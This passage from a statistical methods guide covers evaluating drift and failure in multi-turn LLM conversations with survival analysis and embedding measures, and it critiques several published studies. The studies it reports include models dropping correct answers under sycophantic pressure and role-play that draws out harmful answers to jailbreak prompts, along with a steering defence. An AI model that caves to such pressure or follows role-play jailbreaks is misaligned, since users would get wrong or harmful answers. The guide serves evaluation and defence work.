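In the running example, the violation rate doubles over 40 turns, but the hazard of a first failure falls. Chats with a strong tendency to fail do so early and leave the risk set, so the remaining chats are increasingly the reliable ones. The figures below assume that the tendency to fail varies across chats according to a gamma distribution, a common choice, with enough spread to produce an ICC of about 0.2.

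| Turn | Violation rate, all chats | Hazard of a first failure | Chats still without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 20 | 14.9% | 3.1% | 34% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 26% |
| 40 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 21% |

If every chat had the same violation rate at each turn, only about one in 700 would reach turn 40 without a failure. Every chat in this example gets worse as it goes on, but an evaluator who looked only at the falling hazard might conclude that the assistant improves.

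A frailty model allows for differences in risk between chats by multiplying each chat's hazard by an unobserved factor. But the data include only the first failure in each chat, and a falling hazard looks much the same whether the assistant improves or the riskier chats fail early and drop out. The frailty estimate therefore depends heavily on the distribution assumed for the unobserved factor. To measure drift, the evaluator should use every failure, not only the first. Survival analysis is better suited to predicting how many chats will stay free of failures.

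### Regression models for failure times

Logistic hazard regression needs one row for each turn at which a chat is at risk. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* lays out its data this way: a patient who dies in the third year has the outcomes 0, 0, 1, and one who is still alive when observation ends has only zeros. The ten support chats produce 178 rows with six ones. An ordinary logistic regression then fits:

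log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β × x

Here α(t) gives each turn its own baseline, and x could be 1 for an angry customer and 0 for a calm one. In this model, anger multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at every turn, unless the evaluator adds an interaction with turn number.

Using several rows per chat does not violate the independence assumption here. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026) explain in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* that the calculation uses only one row per subject at any moment. This reasoning holds when each subject can fail at most once. Chats that share a script still need a correction for clustering.

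The Cox model describes the hazard as a baseline of any shape multiplied by exp(β × x). Therneau and colleagues compare it to a lottery. At each failure, every chat in the risk set holds exp(β × x) tickets, and the chat that fails is the winner. The fitted β is the one that best predicts the winners. If the hazard ratio for angry versus calm customers is 2, and the risk set has one chat with an angry customer and two with calm customers, the angry customer's chat has a 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 50% chance of being the one that fails.

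With fixed covariates, the Cox model assumes that the ratio between two chats' hazards stays constant. Breheny notes that this need not hold when covariates change over time, because the ratio then changes with them. The Cox model also assumes continuous time, so software has to approximate when many chats fail at the same turn. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* uses a discrete version for Alzheimer's research:

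hazard = 1 − (1 − baseline hazard)^exp(β × x)

With a baseline hazard of 10% and exp(β × x) = 2, this gives 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

An accelerated failure time (AFT) model describes the failure time itself:

log T = μ + β × x + σ × noise

If exp(β) is 0.5, anger halves the typical failure time, for example from turn 20 to turn 10. The evaluator has to choose a distribution for the noise, and the results depend on that choice, especially for predictions beyond the observed turns.

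| Method | Result | Assumption about the failure process |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | Survival curve | None about its shape |
| Logistic hazard regression | Odds ratio | Constant over turns, unless modelled otherwise |
| Cox model | Hazard ratio | Constant effect of each covariate |
| AFT model | Factor that stretches or shrinks failure times | The chosen distribution is right |
| Difference in RMST | Turns gained before failure | None about the shape, but both groups need data up to the limit |

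All five methods also assume that censoring is non-informative. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* defines this as censoring unrelated to the outcome or the covariates. Regression models can usually relax this assumption by allowing censoring to depend on the covariates they include.

### Predicting when models abandon a correct answer

*Time-To-Inconsistency* applies these methods to the benchmark from *Firm or Fickle?*. The nine models answered 700 multiple-choice questions. If a model's first answer was correct, the conversation continued with up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a false claim of expertise. The first wrong answer counted as the failure.

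The paper uses "drift" for movement in the user's messages, not the model's behaviour. It uses embeddings to measure the distance between consecutive messages and sums these into a cumulative distance. In the Cox model, a large jump from the previous message raised the hazard, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. A greater cumulative distance lowered the hazard, with ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The paper concludes that abrupt shifts are catastrophic and gradual ones protective.

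Its best AFT models had a C-index of 0.874 on held-out conversations. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which an AFT model correctly predicts which one fails first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each conversation was entirely in either the training set or the test set, but the same question could appear in training with one language model and in testing with another, which may have made prediction easier.

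The paper also tested a monitor on 140 conversations. It alerted in 76% of those that failed and 19% of those that survived. How useful that is depends on how common failures are. If 10% of a company's conversations failed, only 31% of the alerts would be correct:

0.10 × 0.76 / (0.10 × 0.76 + 0.90 × 0.19) = 0.31

### When survival creates the predictor

The AFT models use summaries of distance over the whole conversation. Cumulative distance grows with every message, so a large total can be a result of the conversation surviving longer.

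Suppose 1,000 conversations have a 20% hazard in each of eight rounds, whatever the user writes. In half of them each message lies 0.4 from the previous one, and in the other half 0.6. Grouping the conversations by total distance gives:

| Total distance | Conversations | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or less | 580 | 100% |
| More than 2.0 | 420 | 60% |

Distance appears strongly protective, although it has no effect. Even the smaller steps add up to 3.2 over eight rounds, so a conversation with a total below 3.2 must have failed.

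The bias disappears when the evaluator uses only the distance accumulated so far. At round 4, 256 of the remaining conversations have a distance of 1.6 and another 256 have a distance of 2.4. About 51 in each group fail at that round, so the hazard ratio is 1.

Averaging the distance per round can reverse the bias instead of removing it. Suppose the first step, from the original question to the first challenge, is 0.8 and every later step is 0.4. A conversation that fails at round 1 then averages 0.8, while one that reaches round 8 averages 0.45. Large jumps now appear to increase the risk of failure, though again they have no effect.

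Medical researchers made the same mistakes with chemotherapy. Therneau and colleagues describe a 1981 analysis that grouped breast cancer patients by the share of the planned dose they eventually received. Patients who died early could not finish their treatment, so low doses appeared to cause early death. A later attempt used each patient's share of the dose planned up to their last visit. This made smaller doses look protective, because doctors reduced doses more often in later cycles. Therneau and colleagues also labelled lung cancer patients as "responders" at random, with a 5% chance at each monthly visit. The meaningless label produced a hazard ratio of 1.9 (p < 0.001). Their rule is that a covariate may depend on anything in the past but must not use future information.

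The paper's Brier scores may be a sign of this problem. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome (1 or 0), so predicting 50% for every conversation would score 0.25. The log-normal AFT model scored 0.265 at round 4, slightly worse than that, but a perfect 0.000 at round 8, the last round. Such a large improvement is odd unless the model's inputs reveal which conversations lasted that long. However, the calculation may also have left out conversations censored at round 8, and the outcome is easy to predict if only failures remain.

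*Time-To-Inconsistency* argues that the AFT models do better because the proportional hazards assumption fails. That explanation doesn't work for its Weibull version. The Weibull hazard is:

h(t) = k × t^(k − 1) / λ^k

If a covariate doubles λ, the hazard falls by a factor of 2^k at every turn, so this model makes the same proportional hazards assumption. The Cox models' Brier scores reached about 0.45 at round 8, far worse than predicting 50% every time. Scores that poor suggest a problem with how the predictions were made, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of model suits conversations.

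### Does cumulative distance protect when measured turn by turn?

*Time-To-Inconsistency* cites the agreement between the Cox and AFT models as evidence that the protective effect is not a statistical artefact. The AFT result adds little support. The Cox result is stronger evidence because it uses the distance accumulated so far and compares conversations at the same round, when all of them have received the same number of messages. Survival time therefore cannot create the effect as it does in the example, but the Cox result has other problems.

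The covariates overlap because cumulative distance includes the latest jump. Suppose the hazard ratios per unit of distance are 3 for the latest jump and 0.4 for cumulative distance. A jump of one unit raises both measures by one, so it multiplies the current hazard by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the large harmful and protective effects almost cancel. Highly correlated covariates often have large estimated coefficients of opposite sign, and small changes in the data can alter both.

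The messages also come from eight fixed templates. In one of the benchmark's designs, a conversation repeats a single template, so consecutive challenges are nearly identical. In the other, all eight appear in random order, and cumulative distance depends on which templates have already appeared. If the false claim of expertise causes the most failures and is also far from the other messages, conversations that survive it will have a large cumulative distance and only milder challenges left. Li and colleagues found in *Firm or Fickle?* that Llama was especially sensitive to that challenge.

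An evaluator could check for this by adding covariates to the Cox model for the current template and those already used, then refitting the model without the latest jump. If cumulative distance still lowers the hazard, the claim becomes more credible. A new experiment could vary the distance while keeping the type of challenge fixed.

The paper has not established that gradual movement protects a model, because one of its own findings suggests the opposite. It reports that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative distance had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. The same figures appear in a table that groups conversations by predicted risk, so the reference to cumulative distance may be a mistake.

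### The claim-or-defer study

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, which psychologists use to study self-control in children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could keep waiting for two marshmallows or take one, which counted as failure and ended the run. They ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, varying the agent's persona, whether it had to question itself with a tool, and whether it saw other agents' actions.

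The reported failure rate was 17.6%, and 6.2% of agents failed at the first opportunity. In a logistic hazard model, a child persona multiplied the odds of failure by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.60. Mandatory self-questioning raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.10.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe three hazard shapes. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama-3.1-8B had an early peak followed by a late rise. Averaging over models would hide these differences. But the classification is loose, because Qwen3-235B appears among the nearly flat models in one place and the early-spike models in another. The prompts also stated how many minutes had passed, so a late rise may reflect the stated time as well as the conversation's length.

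The paper reports a restricted mean survival time (RMST) of 16.47 steps, but if 82.45% of agents wait all 20 steps, the RMST must be at least 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49. Counting the steps from 0 to 19 makes 16.47 possible, but then failing agents must have lasted only about 4.6 steps on average, which conflicts with their reported median of about 17. The 14,025 failures are also 16.6% of all trajectories, whereas the 82.45% figure implies a failure rate of 17.6%. The higher rate may be an average over experimental conditions of unequal size.

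Agents that saw each other's actions were not independent, because when one took the marshmallow, the others could imitate it. In that condition, 5.0% of the failure explanations cited other agents' behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues do not report adjusting for clustering by group or using robust standard errors, so their analysis appears to treat every trajectory as independent.

Dependence between failures matters most for small effects. With 14,000 independent failures split about evenly between two conditions, the log odds ratio would have a standard error of about 0.017. The self-questioning effect, a log odds ratio of 0.093, would lose significance if dependence made the standard error 2.8 times as large. The persona effects are far too large for dependence to matter. Resampling whole groups of agents would give standard errors that account for it.

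The groups also show how the risk set changes. Agents' average exposure to failing peers could appear to fall over time, because Bogdanov and colleagues calculated it only for agents that had not yet failed. Agents that had seen many others fail were more likely to have failed themselves and so were no longer included in the average.

### False alarms accumulate

A judge's small error rate becomes a large one when the outcome is the first flagged reply. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, independently at each turn, the chance that it marks a faultless conversation as failed is:

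by turn 20: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

by turn 40: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%

The false alarms affect fewer chats if they cluster in certain ones. Failures recorded late in a chat are especially likely to be false alarms. In the running example, the true hazard at turn 40 is only 2%, so about half of the first flags at that turn would be false.

The best remedy is for a person to read each chat's flagged replies in order until they find a real violation. If the judge catches every violation, this would take about 110 readings for the 100 support chats, instead of 4,000. A judge that misses violations will still date some failures too late, so people should also read a sample of the replies it did not flag.

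A second judge can confirm each flag, but this helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, only 1.6% of faultless chats would receive a confirmed false flag by turn 40. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, about 28% would. Requiring two flagged turns instead of a second judge would lower the false-failure rate to 19%, but that measures the time to a second violation, so failure would have to be redefined.

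The evaluator can also correct the curve. If the judge catches every violation and its false alarms are independent, observed survival is true survival multiplied by 0.98^t. In the running example, observed survival at turn 40 would be 9.3%, and dividing by 0.446 recovers the true 21%. The correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity, because an estimate of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would raise the divisor to 0.669 and lower the corrected figure to 14%. Evaluators can repeat the analysis over a range of plausible error rates, as researchers do when they test whether hazard ratios are robust to mistaken diagnoses.

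### Recovery and repeated failures

Two assistants can have the same survival curve but behave differently after a failure. Suppose both have a 5% chance of breaking the rule after a reply that kept it. After a reply that broke it, assistant A has a 90% chance of keeping the rule in the next reply, and assistant B has a 10% chance. For each assistant, 13% of chats reach turn 40 without a failure, but in the long run A breaks the rule in about 5% of replies and B in 33%.

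He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, model this with a two-state Markov chain. They estimate the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn and the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. The long-run accuracy is then:

chance of wrong → correct / (chance of correct → wrong + chance of wrong → correct)

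In one experiment, researchers challenged models nine times on multiple-choice questions. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 1.5 Flash "Are you sure?" about mathematics problems, its accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the fitted long-run accuracy was 25.8%. Most of that decline is therefore extrapolated. The statistical model assumes that the next answer depends only on whether the current one is correct, with the same probabilities for every question. If Gemini changes its answers more readily on some questions than on others, switching may slow after the early turns, and accuracy may level off above 25.8%.

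A model can also recover by chance. On very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose roughly 2 points from about 10% over the follow-ups. Random switching can produce such a rise, as He and colleagues point out, because a model that starts with mostly wrong answers will sometimes switch to a correct one.

Some scores give little weight to recovery, even though they count every round. *Firm or Fickle?* multiplies the mark at round i by γ^i, with γ below 1/2, and adds up the results. The first follow-up therefore outweighs all later ones together. A model that is correct at the first follow-up and wrong at every later one scores higher than a model that fails at the first and is correct at every later one.

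A model for repeated events keeps a chat in the risk set after each violation. Rows from the same chat are then correlated, so the model needs cluster-robust standard errors. In an example from Therneau and colleagues, a trial with 128 patients and 76 infections, this correction raised the standard error of the treatment effect from 0.26 to 0.31. For the support chats, a repeated-events model would use many more violations, since a first-failure analysis uses only about 79 of the 600 expected.

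### Conversations that end early

A competing risk is an event that makes the failure impossible, such as a transfer to a human agent. Suppose that at each turn an assistant has a 5% chance of failing and, if it doesn't fail, a 5% chance of transferring the customer. If transfers are counted as censored, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates that 87% of chats fail by turn 40. This is the share that would fail if there were no transfers. With transfers, about 50% of chats fail by then, because many customers are transferred first. To calculate this share, called the cumulative incidence, the evaluator multiplies the proportion of chats still open and free of failure at the start of each turn by the hazard (here 5%), then adds up the results.

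Early endings bias the Kaplan–Meier estimate if they are related to the risk of failure. Suppose half of the chats are tense, with a 10% hazard at every turn, and half are calm, with a 2% hazard. If every chat continued, 39% would get through turn 20 without a failure. Now suppose customers in tense chats also have a 10% chance of leaving after each turn. Calm chats then make up too much of the risk set, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 49%. Estimating separate curves for tense and calm chats and then averaging them recovers the correct 39%, but only if the evaluator has recorded which chats were tense.

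The assistant's own behaviour can end a conversation too. A customer who receives a firm refusal may leave at once, while one who senses hesitation keeps asking. The risk set then loses the chats in which the assistant was most reliable, and the survival estimate is too low. If customers leave after receiving a false promise, the first failure is still recorded, but any later violations are missing. The claim-or-defer task has this limit by design, because taking the marshmallow ends the run and makes recovery impossible.

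An evaluator who doesn't know why customers left can still calculate bounds on survival. In the ten-chat example, if the two chats that ended early had continued to turn 40, both might have contained a failure or neither might have, so survival in that sample is between 20% and 40%. Simulated customers who always continue to turn 40 avoid the problem, but they may not respond to a refusal as real customers would.

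## Measuring movement in embedding space

Embedding measures track how far the vectors that represent texts move during a conversation. They do not require choosing a score in advance, but a distance does not show what changed or whether the change matters.

Most studies use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b)/(|a| × |b|)

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Luo and Laban (2026) point out in *SPASM* that it equals half the squared straight-line distance between the vectors after each is rescaled to length 1.

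### Six measures of movement

Suppose an assistant that does not drift answers the same probe at each of 40 turns, and any two answers are 0.12 apart on average because of random wording. If e(t) is the embedding at turn t, six common measures give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers | Average without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from baseline | distance(e(1), e(t)) | How different is this answer from the first one? | 0.12 |
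| Step length | distance(e(t − 1), e(t)) | How much do answers change from turn to turn? | 0.12 |
| Path length | Sum of all step lengths | How much movement was there in total, including back and forth? | 4.68 |
| Net displacement | distance(e(1), e(40)) | How far from the start did the chat end? | 0.12 |
| Area under the drift curve | Sum of distances from baseline | How far away were the answers, and for how long? | 4.68 |
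| Projection | (e(t) − e(1)) · v, where v has length 1 | How far did answers move in a chosen direction? | 0 |

Path length grows by 0.12 every turn even though nothing is drifting, so long chats always seem to have moved more than short ones. It is also highly persistent because it is a running total, and using it to predict failure creates the survival bias described in the previous section. The area under the drift curve grows in the same way. Dividing that area by the number of turns gives an average distance that evaluators can compare between chats of different lengths.

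Projection is the only measure in the table that averages zero when there is no drift, because random movements in opposite directions cancel. For the support chats, v could point from the average embedding of replies that follow the rules to the average embedding of replies that break them. The evaluator should compute v from a separate set of labelled replies. If v is instead the direction from turn 1 to turn 40 in the same chats, the answers will appear to move along it even if they vary only at random.

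### What to embed

Embedding whole replies is easy, but the vectors reflect the customer's latest question as much as the assistant's behaviour. Embedding a window of recent dialogue gives smoother curves, partly because neighbouring windows share much of their text. For measuring drift, it is best to embed answers to a fixed probe question, asked in a copy of the chat that is then discarded, because the question never changes. Some embedding models ignore text beyond a length limit, so the evaluator should check that late replies fit within it.

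A separate model computes a text embedding from the finished reply, so this method works with any assistant. Internal activations are the numbers the assistant computes while producing the reply, and reading them requires access to its weights. Activations may differ between two replies with identical wording, so a change in activations does not necessarily mean a change in behaviour. An evaluator therefore shouldn't combine embedding distances and activation distances on one scale.

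### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between answers when nothing has changed. Suppose the shop's evaluator asks the refund probe in 100 fresh contexts and after turn 40 in 100 chats. Two fresh answers differ by 0.12 on average, two turn-40 answers from different chats by 0.14, and a fresh answer and a turn-40 answer by 0.15. Reporting 0.15 as the drift would be badly misleading, since most of that distance is random variation. The correction is:

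2 × 0.15 − 0.12 − 0.14 = 0.04

To see what this number means, let all vectors have length 1, and let m₀ and m₄₀ be the mean vectors of the fresh and turn-40 answers. The average cosine distance between the groups is 1 − m₀ · m₄₀, and the average within a group is 1 − |m|². Substituting these gives:

2 × (1 − m₀ · m₄₀) − (1 − |m₀|²) − (1 − |m₄₀|²) = |m₀ − m₄₀|²

The result is the squared distance between the mean vectors, so the means are √0.04 = 0.2 apart.

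This measure misses changes in spread alone. If answers vary in new ways but their mean stays the same, it gives zero. If the average distance between turn-40 answers doubled from 0.12 to 0.24 around the same direction, it would give only 0.004. An evaluator who cares about erratic answers should compare the two within-group distances directly, or use ordinary straight-line distances in the same formula. The result of the second method, called the energy distance, is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

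Drift in opposite directions also cancels out. If half the chats make the assistant more apologetic and the other half make it more curt, the mean may not move. To detect such drift, the evaluator can draw several answers from each chat's history, apply the formula to each chat separately and average the results.

The same algebra shows why path length is a poor measure of drift. If the mean answer moved 0.2 in a straight line over 39 equal steps, the drift would add only 0.0005 to a path length of nearly 5.

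### A permutation test for the distance

To test whether 0.04 could arise by chance, the evaluator can adapt the whole-chat swaps from the maximum-statistic test:

1. Match each chat's turn-40 answers with an equal number of fresh answers.

2. Calculate the corrected distance, using only pairs of answers from different chats.

3. Toss a coin for each chat. On tails, swap the labels "fresh" and "turn 40" for all of its answers together.

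4. Recalculate the distance and repeat 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of results, counting the original, that are at least as large as the original.

The number of chats limits how small the p-value can be. Five chats allow 32 patterns of swaps, but each pattern gives the same distance as the one that swaps the other chats instead, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 1/16.

### How large the floor can be

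Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured the floor differently. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted text from another run at step 15. An algorithm sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters, and a run counted as switched if it ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same starting text.

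Two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time. Inserting 20 tokens (about 15 words) raised this rate to 41.5%, and inserting 400 tokens raised it to 67.0%. Subtracting the 34.7% baseline leaves effects of 6.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Without the undisturbed runs as a control, an evaluator would have reported that inserting about 40 tokens redirects half of all runs.

Most of the movement was also temporary. With 400 tokens inserted, 69 of 200 runs changed cluster at the insertion, but only 32 of those were in the new cluster at the end. These loops had no human user and mostly weren't chats, so the 35% floor may not apply elsewhere. But any study that sorts conversations into clusters needs the same control, because a trivial difference in wording can move a text near a boundary into another cluster.

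### Drift curves from probes

Luo and Laban used probe questions to test whether a simulated client kept its assigned persona while talking to another model. They asked the client about its values, its motivation and how it coped with stress, once before the conversation and again at set turns in separate calls. The distances between the later answers and the initial ones gave a drift curve, which they summarized by the area under it.

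One experiment compared two ways of presenting the history to the client. One was an ordinary transcript with standard role labels, and the other marked each message as coming from the client itself or from its partner. It used 50 personas, with three conversations each and at most 20 messages per conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, the new labels reduced the average distance by 0.024 for values, 0.042 for coping and 0.031 for motivation. Across three models and three probes, eight of the nine reductions were significant. Part of the apparent persona drift therefore came from how the software labelled the messages.

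Comparing two conditions is sounder than interpreting either curve alone, because subtracting one curve from the other removes most of the noise floor they share. The p-values are less convincing. The models ran at temperature 0, so a persona's three conversations may have been nearly identical, which would make the effective sample closer to 50 than 150. For Qwen-Plus, the reduction on the motivation probe was 0.11 standard deviations, yet the paper reports p < 0.001. An unpaired test with 150 independent conversations per condition would give p ≈ 0.34. A value below 0.001 would require closely matched pairs or counting each turn as a separate observation.

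### Attractors and their null tests

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* examines where conversations end up, using 20-turn debates on 20 topics. Each debate was between two copies of one model or two different models. To reduce the effect of topic, the paper subtracts the average embedding of all replies on a topic from each reply's embedding. It concludes that each model's final replies fall in their own region, and that models pull each other towards these regions.

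Its main separation score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies divided by the spread of one model's replies, with values above 1 taken as evidence of separate regions. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the squared distance between their means plus both spreads, so the score is above 1 even for identical groups. Subtracting the spreads, as in the noise-floor formula, leaves a squared distance between means of 0.115 for Nemotron and Gemini Flash, the pair with the lowest score. Chance would give about 0.02 with 20 topics, so the two models seem to differ, but by less than Nemotron's own spread across topics, which is 0.375.

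The paper measures how far a debate partner pulls a model by projecting the model's final position onto the line between the two models' usual positions. A value of 0 means the model ended where it does when debating itself, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual position along that line. Averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

These values also need a null test. The measured movement and the line both start at the model's usual endpoint, so random error in that endpoint makes the pull look larger. If two models had the same distribution of endpoints and did not influence each other, the average pull would still be about 0.5. Replacing the mixed debate's endpoint with one from a repeated self-debate on the same topic would show how much pull arises by chance.

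The paper does provide a null for sideways movement, away from the line between the models. Observed movement averaged 0.817, compared with 0.752 when the researchers substituted a model's self-debate endpoints from other topics. The difference of 0.065 is significant, but the null accounts for 92% of the apparent movement. Judge scores give separate evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves.

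### Topic change mistaken for behaviour change

Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. If customers start with delivery times and end with refunds, the embeddings of the replies move a long way even when the assistant follows every rule. A fixed probe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an assistant that has just discussed shoes may mention shoes in its answer. Comparing chats on the same topic, or adding an unrelated-conversation arm, helps show how much of the movement comes from the topic.

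Activations can have the same problem. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models answer 240 questions as the default assistant and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations over each reply, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's projection onto it measures how close the model is to its usual persona.

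A simulated user then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Movement away from the assistant persona was largest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and small in coding and writing. All three models showed this pattern with each of three simulated users.

An embedding of the latest user message alone predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in the model's position. The models may therefore have moved mainly because the messages became more emotional or philosophical, which would be an effect of the new message, u, more than of the history, h. The two are hard to separate because each message also depends on the earlier conversation. Adding the same neutral probe to copies of the therapy and coding conversations would show whether the shift persists when the message is held constant.

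### Results that depend on the embedding model

Embedding models differ in which texts they place close together, so a distance of 0.04 in one model isn't comparable with 0.04 in another. *Attractor States* repeats its analysis with a second model. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68% closer in mixed debates than in self-debates with the first embedding model, and 70% closer with the second. The endpoints of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were only 1% further apart in mixed debates with the first embedding model, but 13% further apart with the second, where the interval excluded zero.

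Kaplanski ranked several kinds of loop on two measures, using three embedding models. The models agreed closely on how well an early position predicted the final cluster, with correlations of 0.8 and 1.0 between the main model's ranking and the other two. For a measure of the complexity of the spread, the correlations were −0.4 and 0, so that measure is unreliable for comparing loops across embedding models.

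Other choices can matter as much. With 200 inserted tokens, 31% of runs moved to a new cluster and ended there when Kaplanski embedded single outputs, but 13% did when Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters. With 400 tokens, the share ranged from 10% to 39.5% depending on the clustering method. An evaluator should fix these choices before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with an embedding model from a different developer. Dividing each distance by its own noise floor makes the two analyses easier to compare.

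### Why random movement can look like a smooth arc

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often plot a conversation along the first two of these directions, and a smooth curve there can look like steady movement towards a destination.

A random walk produces the same picture. In a random walk, each position equals the previous one plus an independent random step. With many dimensions and a large number of steps T, the positions on the first two components are approximately proportional to:

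first component: cos(πt/T)

second component: cos(2πt/T)

In a long, high-dimensional random walk, the scores on the first two principal components approximately follow cos(x) and cos(2x). Because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. These components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, so a plot that captures three-quarters of the variation may show only aimless movement. Independent replies around a fixed mean don't produce this arc, but running totals do, and overlapping text windows can produce similar curves.

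A two-dimensional plot can also reverse a result. In *Attractor States*, the spread of Gemini Flash's replies across topics fell by 40% from the first turn to the last when measured in the full embedding space, but grew almost sixfold in the two-dimensional projection.

Evaluators should therefore calculate distances in the full space and use plots only as illustrations. They can also find the components from half of the conversations and project the other half onto them. Drift in a shared direction will appear in both halves, but separate random walks have no direction in common.

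### Checking a distance against scored behaviour

A distance is evidence of behavioural drift only if it changes with a scored behaviour. For the support chats, the evaluator can test whether distance predicts the human-labelled violations within early, middle and late turns separately, so that turn number alone cannot create the correlation. The test should use chats that were not used to choose the measure, and check whether distance predicts violations better than reply length does.

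A second check is to edit replies and measure how far each edit moves the embedding. An embedding model may place "We can refund you" and "We can't refund you" closer together than a short refusal and a long one, even though only the first pair differs in whether the shop can give a refund. If harmless paraphrases move the embedding more than a broken rule does, the measure is unsuitable for measuring behavioural drift.

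The SPASM experiments allow a comparison of this kind. Human annotators marked conversations in which a speaker took over its partner's role, for example when a client began giving advice. The table compares this behaviour, called echoing, with the average fall in distance over the three probes:

| Model | Fall in distance with the new labels | Echoing, ordinary transcript | Echoing, new labels |
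|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.032 | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.024 | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.024 | 19% | 0% |

Both measures improved for every model, but a model's improvement on one was a poor guide to its improvement on the other. Echoing fell more than twice as much for DeepSeek as for Qwen, while distance fell by the same amount for both. *Attractor States* reports a clearer mismatch, in which Grok's replies became more similar to its partners' in embedding space while its stated opinions remained far from theirs.

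Lu and colleagues placed models in different roles and then asked harmful questions. A model's position on the Assistant Axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52), so it explained at most about a quarter of the variance. Roles at a similar distance along the axis could lead to different behaviour. For example, a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel.

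The researchers also prevented the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. This cut harmful replies to prompts designed to bypass safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The intervention provides stronger evidence that the axis affects behaviour than the correlation does, although the experiments did not use long conversations.

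Movement can also accompany an improvement. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let copies of a model talk to each other for 60 messages. The models' answers to surveys about the nature of the world shifted, and their responses to harmful requests became safer on average. An evaluator who finds a large distance in the support chats should therefore have people read some of the replies that moved most and a random sample of the rest before calling the change a failure.

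## Choosing the length and number of conversations

An evaluator with a fixed budget can run many short conversations or a few long ones. The better choice depends on how much scores vary within a conversation and how much conversations differ in their rate of drift. Both kinds of variation depend on the model, the task and the score, so the evaluator usually has to estimate them in a pilot before choosing the study's size.

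### How precision depends on length and number

Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to each of k conversations of T turns and averages the slopes. Each fitted slope misses the conversation's true slope by a random amount. The variance of this error is the residual variance (the variance of the scores around the line) divided by the spread of the turn numbers:

Σ (t − average t)² = (T³ − T)/12

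The true slopes also differ between conversations, and their variance adds to the error. Averaging over k conversations divides the total by k:

variance of average slope = [slope variance + residual variance / ((T³ − T)/12)] / k

Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, use the same expression to plan clinical trials. With a residual standard deviation of 1 and a slope standard deviation of 0.02 per turn, it gives:

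| Conversations | Turns | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.0158 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.0034 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.0029 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.0024 |

Lengthening conversations from 10 to 40 turns makes the estimate more than four times as precise, but going from 40 to 80 reduces the standard error by only 15%. At 80 turns, differences between conversations account for 94% of the variance, and even infinitely long conversations would leave a standard error of 0.0028. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (Basagaña and Spiegelman, 2022) shows that when slopes vary between participants, more measurements can raise power only up to a limit, and raising it further requires more participants.

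The formula assumes independent residuals and a straight trend. If residuals followed the AR(1) model with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error for 50 conversations of 40 turns would be about 0.0043 instead of 0.0034. Basagaña and Spiegelman found that a study can need more than three times as many participants when correlations weaken over time as when they stay constant. If the trend is not straight, the average slope may be precise but misleading, for example if behaviour jumps at turn 2 and then stays level.

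### What a pilot can supply

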